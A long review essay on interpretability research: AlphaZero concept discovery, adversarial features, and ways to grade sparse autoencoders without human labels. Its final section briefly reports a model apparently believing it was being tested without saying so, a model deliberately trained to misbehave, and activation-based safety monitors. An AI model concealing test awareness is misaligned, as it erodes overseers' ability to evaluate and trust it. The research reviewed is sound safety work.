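In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used AlphaZero's choices to look for concepts that nobody had defined in advance. They searched its games for positions in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines that its search had considered.

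Let $z_t^+$ be the network's representation after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ the representation after $t$ moves of a worse one. Schut and colleagues looked for a vector $v$ with as few non-zero entries as possible that is more strongly present throughout the chosen line:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T .$$

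A vector of zeros satisfies these inequalities as written, so a useful solution also needs a margin between the two sides. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something. Each vector is a candidate concept, and other positions where it satisfies the same inequalities serve as examples of the concept.

The first filter tests whether a candidate is *teachable*. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that agrees with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the example positions. Schut and colleagues trained it to imitate the final version on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. They compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, since imitating a stronger player might help whatever the positions. The filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. For the concepts they illustrate, 50 passes through a small set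 of examples taught the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training would have.

The second filter tests for *novelty*. Schut and colleagues ran positions from human games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and computed the main directions in which each set of representations varies. They then measured how well the first $k$ directions of each set could reconstruct the candidate:

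$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2 .$$

The score is positive if AlphaZero's games provide the better reconstruction. Candidates passed this second filter only if their score was positive for every $k$ tried. This requirement removed 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the first filter. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both.

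This test of novelty is rather indirect because it compares AlphaZero's games with human games, and grandmasters may understand ideas that they rarely get to play. The candidates also came from AlphaZero's games, which probably gives the directions from those games an advantage.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

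| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant, but with that mix of gains, ties and losses the standard error must be at least about 0.3. A simple test that counts only the eight gains and two losses gives a p-value of 0.11. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, which seems right.

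It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general, though they think players this strong do so anyway. The study had no comparison group for the grandmasters, as it did for the network student, whose comparison group learned from random positions.

The individual puzzles are more persuasive than the totals. In one, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, gaining a lasting advantage that depended on that weakness rather than an immediate win. One grandmaster's score on puzzles with this concept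 rose from zero to two out of four. Yet Schut and colleagues say it is not clear exactly what the examples have in common, so if the grandmaster did learn the concept, it is one that nobody has yet put into words.

We can't tell from the study how many of AlphaZero's concepts are alien to people, because it filters out concepts that can't be taught from examples. Many of the rejected candidates may have been noise, or plans that worked in only one position, but the filter would also have removed any real concepts that were too difficult to teach. A concept could also pass the filter and still be alien to people, since the student was another version of AlphaZero. The five concepts on which the grandmasters did not improve might be examples, but four puzzles per concept are far too few to tell.

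### Patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers provide stronger evidence that networks use distinctions people miss. A change too small for people to notice can make a classifier label a photograph of a dog as a cat. Images altered in this way are called *adversarial examples*. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the classifier may be responding to a pattern that does help to identify cats, whereas researchers had often treated such examples as malfunctions.

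Suppose a pattern detector $f$ returns a number for each image $x$, and the label $y$ is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for other things. The pattern is useful if $f(x)$ tends to have the same sign as $y$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 .$$

It is *robust* if this remains true when an adversary makes the worst possible small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0 .$$

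A *non-robust* pattern is useful on ordinary images but fails the second condition.

To show that classifiers learn from such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues altered every picture in a training set so that an existing classifier mistook it for a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the picture as that class. To a person, the new set showed dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". A network trained from scratch on this set correctly classified 63% of unaltered test pictures, where guessing would have scored 10%. In a second version, the visible content of each picture consistently pointed to the wrong class, and a network trained on it still scored 44%.

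Several critics have questioned whether these patterns are properties of the world. In a discussion published in the journal *Distill*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are just bugs. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from unaltered pictures that are all mislabeled, if the labels are another network's mistakes. This suggests that the labels can pass on some of what the other network learned. In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues found that non-robust patterns were much less useful to networks trained by other methods, such as reconstructing hidden parts of an image.

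The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested in 2020 that some of the patterns may be *artefacts*, produced by the data and the way a network processes it, much as a lens flare depends on both the light and the camera. An artefact can still be informative once someone understands how it arises. People may also be somewhat sensitive to these patterns. In a study reported in 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues asked participants which of two subtly altered pictures looked more like a cat. One had been altered to make a network classify it as a cat, and participants chose that one slightly more often than chance.

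If a concept is any way of sorting inputs, a non-robust pattern for "cat" is a concept. It also passes a version of Schut and colleagues' test, because a second network can learn it from examples. But people may be able to understand a pattern that they can't see. We can't see the ultraviolet markings that bees see on flowers, for example, but we understand what they are. Someone who could describe a non-robust pattern mathematically might understand it equally well.

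Even so, non-robust patterns expose a weakness in gold labels. On ordinary photographs, a non-robust pattern for "cat" agrees with the label much of the time, so a latent that detects the pattern could score well and be named "cat". The score would be evidence that the latent separates the right photographs, but not that it responds to anything people mean by the word.

### Would new words help?

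AlphaZero's plans and the patterns in the photographs have no names. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that we should invent names for such concepts. They assume that people and models conceptualise the world differently, even when the two appear to share a concept. For example, researchers found a unit in a language model that distinguished favourable from unfavourable reviews and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment$_M$", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from ours in ways nobody has yet worked out.

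Their experiments add a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google. A model represents each word it reads by a vector, and they trained only the vector of the new word, $E_w$, leaving the rest of the model unchanged:

$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big] .$$

Here $x$ is a request containing the new word, $y_c$ is a response that fits the intended meaning, and $y_r$ is one that does not. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low if the model prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$. Nothing else changes, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

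One word replaced "ensure" in requests for responses of a certain length. The ordinary model never met the length requirements in the test requests, but it often did with the new word. Another word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. With the new word, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

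Both of those words taught the model a human concept, while the third, "good$_M$", was meant to teach people one of the model's. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own responses, and trained the word on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When then asked for an "extremely good$_M$" response, Gemma gave responses that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good$_M$". Asking for the latter could produce a refusal, even to give a recipe for tiramisu, and refusals were often Gemma's lowest-scoring responses. Impressively, the word worked with "not", which had played no part in its training. However, we can say "Gemma gives refusals low scores" in ordinary English, so the experiment found nothing that our existing vocabulary can't express. It also didn't test whether people understood the word any better than that sentence.

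Hewitt and colleagues reply to one objection, that existing words are enough, by conceding that a long description might be possible for any concept but arguing that it would be too cumbersome to use. If English had no word for "house", we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse" either. This is a good reason to want new words, but it is a weaker claim than the paper's title makes, and it is not obvious how alien concepts fit with it.

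Other critics prefer a complete map of a model's components, or an exact account of its mechanism without abstraction. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that such maps are feasible for large models, and point out that mapping every connection in a worm's nervous system did not give biologists an understanding of the worm. They add that anyone giving an exact account must still choose a level of detail, since nobody would want an account of every atom.

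Hewitt and colleagues don't expect the gap to close by itself as models improve. They argue that it may have narrowed while models were catching up with people, but that systems that surpass us will widen it again, because by definition they can do things we don't know how to do. This is plausible for AlphaZero, but doing something better doesn't always require different concepts, since a calculator outperforms us at arithmetic using the same numbers we do.

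### Do capable models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues make a more developed case for convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They propose that as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even if one learns from text and another from images, because all the data come from the same world. To test this, they took captioned pictures and compared each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. The overlap was still small, at most about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours.

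Later evidence on whether models' representations converge is mixed. In 2025, Jha and colleagues translated between the vectors that different models assign to texts without matched pairs, which should be possible only if the vectors have similar arrangements. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, describe a challenge by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, who corrected the similarity measures for model size. After the correction, the evidence that whole representations converge was much weaker, but items that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be close neighbours in others.

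Results from AlphaZero suggest that convergence may depend on how many equally good choices a task allows. Three training runs that began from different random weights arrived at similar values for the pieces, close to the ones people use. But in a well-known opening where many experts consider two replies equally good, two of four runs strongly preferred one reply and two the other. Training on the same game can therefore produce equally strong players that prefer different moves when neither is clearly better, though a difference in preferred moves doesn't show that the runs had different concepts.

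Pierucci and colleagues note that two models could converge on the same distinction even if people have no concept for it. The altered photographs are a possible example, since a picture that fools one classifier often fools others trained separately. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers having learned the same non-robust patterns. Agreement between models is therefore a reason to think that a distinction is more than an accident of one training run, but not that a human label for it exists.

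### Could anyone recognise an untranslatable concept?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a completely untranslatable set of concepts makes no sense. He held that having a conceptual scheme goes with having a language, so two schemes differ only if people can't translate one language into the other. To count some activity as speaking an untranslatable language, we would need a reason to think its sentences were largely true. But we understand truth in another language through translation, as when we say that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. So nothing could show us that an activity was both a language and untranslatable.

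When applied to neural networks, Davidson's argument is weakest in its link between concepts and language. AlphaZero produces no language, yet researchers can establish, without any translation, that a direction in its network distinguishes good plans from bad ones and that another network plays better after learning from examples of it. Davidson could reply that they have found a mechanism, not a concept. That would matter to a theory of mind, but a method for explaining AlphaZero's moves would still be incomplete if it missed the mechanism.

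Thomas Nagel raised a different objection in 1986. He imagined people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They could not understand general relativity, and an argument like Davidson's might wrongly persuade them that there was nothing to understand. So the argument shows at most that we couldn't recognise an alien scheme, and one could still exist.

Davidson's main target is total failure of translation, but a language model trained on human text shares a great deal with us, so a concept that people lack would be a local gap in a mostly shared scheme. His claim about partial failures is more modest. To interpret someone, we have to assume that most of their beliefs are true, and we can then describe any remaining disagreement as a difference in concepts or as a difference in opinion, with nothing to settle which it is. If a model groups "three" with "third", we could say that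 it has its own category or that it is wrong about what a cardinal is. An evaluation that uses gold labels always treats the grouping as an error.

Pierucci and colleagues accept that we might find a concept we can't translate, and try to explain how we could. They define *xeno-representations* as distinctions that a model represents and uses but for which no adequate human concept exists. The term is broader than "alien concept" because it includes distinctions for which people might later acquire a concept. Most usefully, they separate identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers could locate a direction, measure when it is active and predict what happens if they change it, without being able to say what it represents.

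They also argue mathematically that a model contains more than people can describe. A finite alphabet yields only countably many finite descriptions. If a network's internal state could take infinitely many values, there would be uncountably many ways to divide those states in two, so some divisions would have no finite description. But a trained network's code and weights fit into a finite file, and anyone can specify a distinction the network computes by pointing to the part of the computation that produces it. No actual network therefore computes the indescribable divisions. Pierucci and colleagues recognise that real networks have finitely many states, so the question for them is how long a description has to be, and that only experiments can show whether models use distinctions we can't interpret.

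Interpretability research keeps finding familiar concepts, but this is weak evidence that models contain little else, because the search would find mostly familiar concepts whatever the model contained. Probes need labels, so they can only test for concepts that someone has already defined, and researchers usually credit even unsupervised methods for latents that people can name.

Pierucci and colleagues propose three tests for concepts that people lack. First, researchers should find the same structure repeatedly across different contexts. Second, changing the structure should have specific effects on the model's behaviour, larger than those of random changes of the same size, and researchers should confirm these effects on new data. Third, attempts to describe the structure should fail or keep producing different descriptions, while the structure stays stable.

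The third test is the difficult one because a latent that blends two ordinary features could be stable and have reliable effects, yet still be hard to describe. A failed description may therefore reflect either a poor method or a concept that people lack. Checking whether independent methods find the same structure, as Pierucci and colleagues also recommend, would help rule out some cases where the method is at fault.

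All of their examples are hypothetical, and some are not very strange. One imagined feature makes words far apart in a text share a letter, which they admit is easy to describe. Another responds to a broken promise, an unexpected chord and an exception to a legal rule, which "violated expectation" already describes fairly well. A concept would be a more convincing candidate if a second network could learn it from examples but human experts could not, even after long study with good explanations. The chess experiment taught both a network and human experts, so researchers could use a larger version to look for such a concept.

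## Can methods be graded without human categories?

A method graded against human labels cannot get credit for finding a concept that people lack, so researchers have looked for other standards. Michael and colleagues withheld the category names in latent subclass learning but still used gold labels to choose its settings. The alternatives below are meant to avoid labels altogether, but most succeed only partly.

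### Does a second run find the same latents?

If a latent is one of the model's own features, a second SAE trained on the same model should learn it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random seed that set their initial weights. Latents have no fixed order, so an algorithm paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

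Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Adding more runs slowly reduced the proportion of unmatched latents. Across nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and was active on fragments of words. A single SAE therefore misses things that another would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide a model's representations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

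Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, they propose that researchers routinely report how well separate runs agree. They measure agreement with the MCC that Chanin used, but compare an SAE's directions with those of a second SAE instead of the true features. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M scored 0.80, where 1 means both runs found the same directions. Average similarity was 0.96 for the most common group of latents and 0.51 for the rarest.

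Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more consistent than TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. The two studies used different models, and Song and colleagues chose each design's settings to maximise its consistency, so I don't expect either ranking to hold generally.

On artificial data, agreement between separate runs was a fairly good guide to whether SAEs had found the true features. With 16 true features, TopK SAEs matched them at 0.97 and ReLU SAEs at 0.63, and agreement between runs was about the same in each case. But when an SAE had 160 latents for 80 features, it matched the true features at 0.95 while runs agreed at only 0.77. Several latents could represent the same feature equally well, and different runs learned different ones. Low agreement is therefore weak evidence that the latents are wrong.

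A method can also be consistently wrong. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. It gives the same directions every time on the same data, whether or not the model uses them. SAEs can repeat mistakes too, because the training objective is the same in every run. In the earlier example of absorption, every SAE could merge "starts with S" into its "snake" latent. This latent would then match perfectly across runs, but its similarity to the true "snake" feature would be only 0.71. The artificial features in Song and colleagues' experiments were not arranged in hierarchies, so the experiments could not reveal this kind of error.

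The consistency score needs no human categories, but Song and colleagues used them to show that it measures something meaningful. They had a language model describe the latents in each matched pair and rate the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.28 for the pairs with the most similar directions and 1.71 for those with the least similar.

### Is there one right set of latents?

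*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) requires more than consistency. It defines a set of units as *canonical* if the set is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided into smaller ones).

*Stitching* tests whether an SAE is complete by adding latents to it from a larger SAE. If the reconstruction improves, the added latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented the same thing, and the new latent should replace an old one instead. On GPT-2 small, larger SAEs contained latents of both kinds. This shows, without any labels, that the smaller SAEs were incomplete, but it can't show whether some larger SAE would be complete.

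To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. A latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Sparsity may cause such combinations. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough, but two have to be active for each object. An SAE with nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one active latent per object.

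This test relies more on human judgement than stitching does. The second SAE is trained to find a sparse breakdown of whatever directions it receives, and the breakdown of "Einstein" is convincing mainly because we recognise the parts. The model might still use "Einstein" as a single unit whose direction resembles those of related concepts. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing an SAE's size to suit the task.

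Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such units may exist after all. They assume that every representation is a sum of a few features from one fixed list:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i .$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i(x)$ is its strength for input $x$, and at most $K$ of the $M$ strengths are above zero. They prove that if the features occur in enough combinations, no other list of features can describe every representation exactly with fewer active at once, and any shorter list must sometimes have at least twice as many active.

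In their example, someone sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves her a word when the two appear together, but describing a tree on its own takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for the tree and the sidewalk work better across all situations.

However, the theorem requires every combination of $K$ features to occur at many relative strengths. Leask and colleagues' coloured shapes don't meet this condition, since nothing is both a square and a circle. Many ordinary categories also exclude each other, so the theorem may not apply to them.

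According to a second theorem, under further assumptions, SAEs too small to hold the whole list should recover the most common features first, and larger SAEs should keep these and add rarer ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this on two models that turn a text into a single vector, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for PCA. Changing the data is a harder test than changing the seed, because PCA passes the seed test automatically.

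These results are evidence against the view that SAEs find something entirely different each time. They are weaker evidence for the theory, which guarantees a minimum overlap but leaves a constant in the formula unspecified, so it doesn't predict 70% rather than, say, 20%. Two SAEs could also share a direction because both make the same mistake.

The theory's third prediction is that a large enough SAE will recover both general and specific features. To test it, the researchers again relied on human categories, using labels for first letters, places and species. On average, the two largest sizes of SAE matched the labels best. For words starting with "a", the match worsened as SAEs grew, as feature splitting would predict, then recovered. This dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had as many active latents as the largest, which suggests that some splitting comes from allowing too few latents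 to be active.

### Recognising a pattern without naming it

Most interpretability scores depend on a written description of the latent, so a low score may reflect a poor description. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell the inputs that activate it from those that don't. A judge sees five short texts, four that activate the latent and one "intruder" that doesn't, and must pick out the intruder. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

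The two researchers acted as the human judges for 105 latents from a small language model. They were right 64% of the time, and 78% of the time on the texts that activated the latents most strongly. A language model's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs, so the model is a reasonable substitute for human judges.

This test avoids some of the problems with gold labels. A latent for ordinals and small cardinals would score badly against the label "cardinal", but a judge who saw "third", "five", "second" and "three" could easily spot a text about fishing as the intruder. The test is lenient for the same reason. The intruder comes from texts that activate other latents and usually won't be a near miss, so a judge can spot it without knowing where the category ends. For example, a "starts with S" latent that doesn't activate on "snake" would probably pass.

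A variation tests whether a latent means the same thing at every activation strength. All five texts activate the latent, but one activates it much more or less strongly than the others. When four texts were from the strongest tenth of activations and one was from the weakest, a language model found the odd one out 51% of the time. With the strengths reversed, it succeeded only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. Texts that activate a latent weakly seem to have less in common, so a description based on its strongest examples may not fit the rest.

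The judge still relies on human categories. Paulo and Belrose treat human judgement as the gold standard, so a latent for a concept that people can't recognise would count as uninterpretable even if it were real. A version of the test that takes less compute replaces the judge with a small model that measures how similar texts are, but it still depends indirectly on descriptions. The off-the-shelf model did badly, so Paulo and Belrose trained it further on about 300 latents chosen for scoring well on tests that use descriptions.

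### What happens when a latent is removed?

Another approach is to ignore what activates a latent and measure what it does. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, remove one latent at a time and record how the model's scores for every possible next word change. For latent $j$ in context $c$, the effect is

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi\big(\hat{h}_{j}^{(c)}\big) - \phi\big(\bar{h}^{(c)}\big),$$

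where $\bar{h}$ is the SAE's normal reconstruction, $\hat{h}_j$ is the reconstruction without latent $j$, and $\phi$ runs the rest of the model and returns the scores. Comparing two reconstructions ensures that the SAE's own errors don't count as an effect of the latent. Repeating this in many contexts shows whether the latent always changes the scores in the same way.

In three types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, few latents had effects that lay along a single direction. Latents associated with facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few directions. Latents associated with operations on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word, mostly had scattered effects.

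Calculating how a latent changes word scores requires no labels, but interpreting the changes does. A latent that helps the model copy a word should raise the score of "enlarged" in one prompt and "apple" in another. These effects share no words, and only someone who has the category "copying" would see them as the same. An evaluation that rewarded latents for affecting the same words each time would therefore penalise this one, even though it reliably does one job.

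Human categories also determined which latents belonged to each group. Hoang and colleagues selected the factual latents using RAVEL's questions about cities and countries, and the others using tasks such as copying. In the ReLU SAE, this gave 12,900 latents for countries and five for copying. It is hard to believe that a fifth of the SAE's latents are about countries, so some of the difference between the groups may come from how the researchers selected the latents.

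### Which matches are due to chance?

With thousands of latents to choose from, some will match any label by accident. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies a statistical method designed to limit the share of such false discoveries. It creates a fake copy of each latent, called a *knockoff*, which has the same pattern of correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to the label. A classifier then learns to predict the label from the real latents and the knockoffs together. Each latent's score is

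$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j| ,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the real latent and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ its weight on the copy.

If a latent is irrelevant, its copy is as likely to get the larger weight as it is. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below $q$, the researcher selects latents with scores of at least

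$$\tau = \min\left\{ t : \frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q \right\} .$$

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents of an SAE on Pythia-70M, using film reviews labelled positive or negative. With $q$ at 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents. The formula implies that at most 11 latents scored below −0.158.

Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow. A latent for ice hockey may be one of the model's own features and be irrelevant to whether a review is favourable. The method may also reject a useful latent if another one carries the same information. Irrelevant latents should produce some negative scores under this method, so those scores don't support the paper's suggestion that certain latents are misleading.

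The 10% limit also depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the real latents. Enkhbayar generated them as though the latents followed a bell-shaped distribution, which is a poor fit for latents that are usually zero. Even with perfect knockoffs, the method would control only for chance. Its prediction target is still sentiment, a human category, so "real" in the title means "related to the sentiment labels".

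### Finding concepts nobody asked for

SAEs might also be judged by whether they tell researchers something useful. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that most of the negative results for SAEs come from tests in which the researcher names the concept beforehand. Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 classification tasks were tests of this kind, as was a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues that used 500 concepts. Wu and colleagues found that simpler methods were better than SAEs at detecting a concept in a text, and that prompting and fine-tuning were better at getting a model to write about one.

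The positive results come from tasks where the goal is to find the concept. Researchers have used SAEs to look for what makes people click on news headlines, what distinguishes the speeches of the two parties in Congress, and what a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem. Ordinary probes can't do these tasks because they need labels. Similarly, Smith and colleagues' SAE was worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful prompts, but it revealed a flaw in their data that nobody had thought to check for.

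Peng, Movva and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher doesn't know that it answers her question, even if she is familiar with the concept itself. "Surprise" would count if she hadn't realised that it predicts clicks. They also define a concept by its description in ordinary language. Under their standard, researchers therefore don't need to choose a category in advance, but an SAE can't get credit for a concept that people have no words for, unless someone first coins one. They accept that SAEs sometimes do well with known concepts, so the distinction between known and unknown concepts doesn't neatly separate SAEs' successes from their failures.

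A successful discovery is also weak evidence that a latent is one of the model's own features. If "surprise" predicts clicks on new headlines, the hypothesis is good even if another training run would never have produced that latent. Failures are harder to interpret because separate runs can share fewer than half their latents, so a concept missing from one SAE may still matter.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also moved towards judging methods by how useful they are. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe shifting from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

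### Checking tools that turn internal activity into text

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, built from interpretable components, but now favours research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less from reading their output. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are an important part of the new work.

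Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one such tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It resembles an SAE with a paragraph of text in place of the latents. One language model turns a representation into a description, and another predicts the representation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study and are trained together without labels, using reconstruction accuracy as the reward.

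Good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the representation, but not that the text is true. The two models could learn to use a phrase with a meaning other than its ordinary one. For example, "the diamond is safe" might stand for "the camera will show a diamond", and the reconstruction would be just as good. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being faithful or even understandable.

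They therefore check the descriptions in other ways. They test whether the text reveals facts that can be inferred from the conversation, such as the user's gender or occupation, and find that it becomes more informative during training. When the tool suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so, they looked for supporting evidence by using other interpretability techniques and changing the prompt. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model deliberately trained to misbehave. These agents did better than agents without it, and sometimes succeeded without seeing the data that caused the misbehaviour.

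Each of these checks still depends on human categories. Someone has to choose gender and occupation as the facts to look for, and the investigation has a right answer only because people decided what the model should do wrong. The same is true of a simpler tool that reads out concepts from a model's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that a new version of the tool is better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but someone has to know what those steps should be in order to score it.

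The checks are still more demanding than matching a latent to a label, because a description has to be consistent with several kinds of evidence. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
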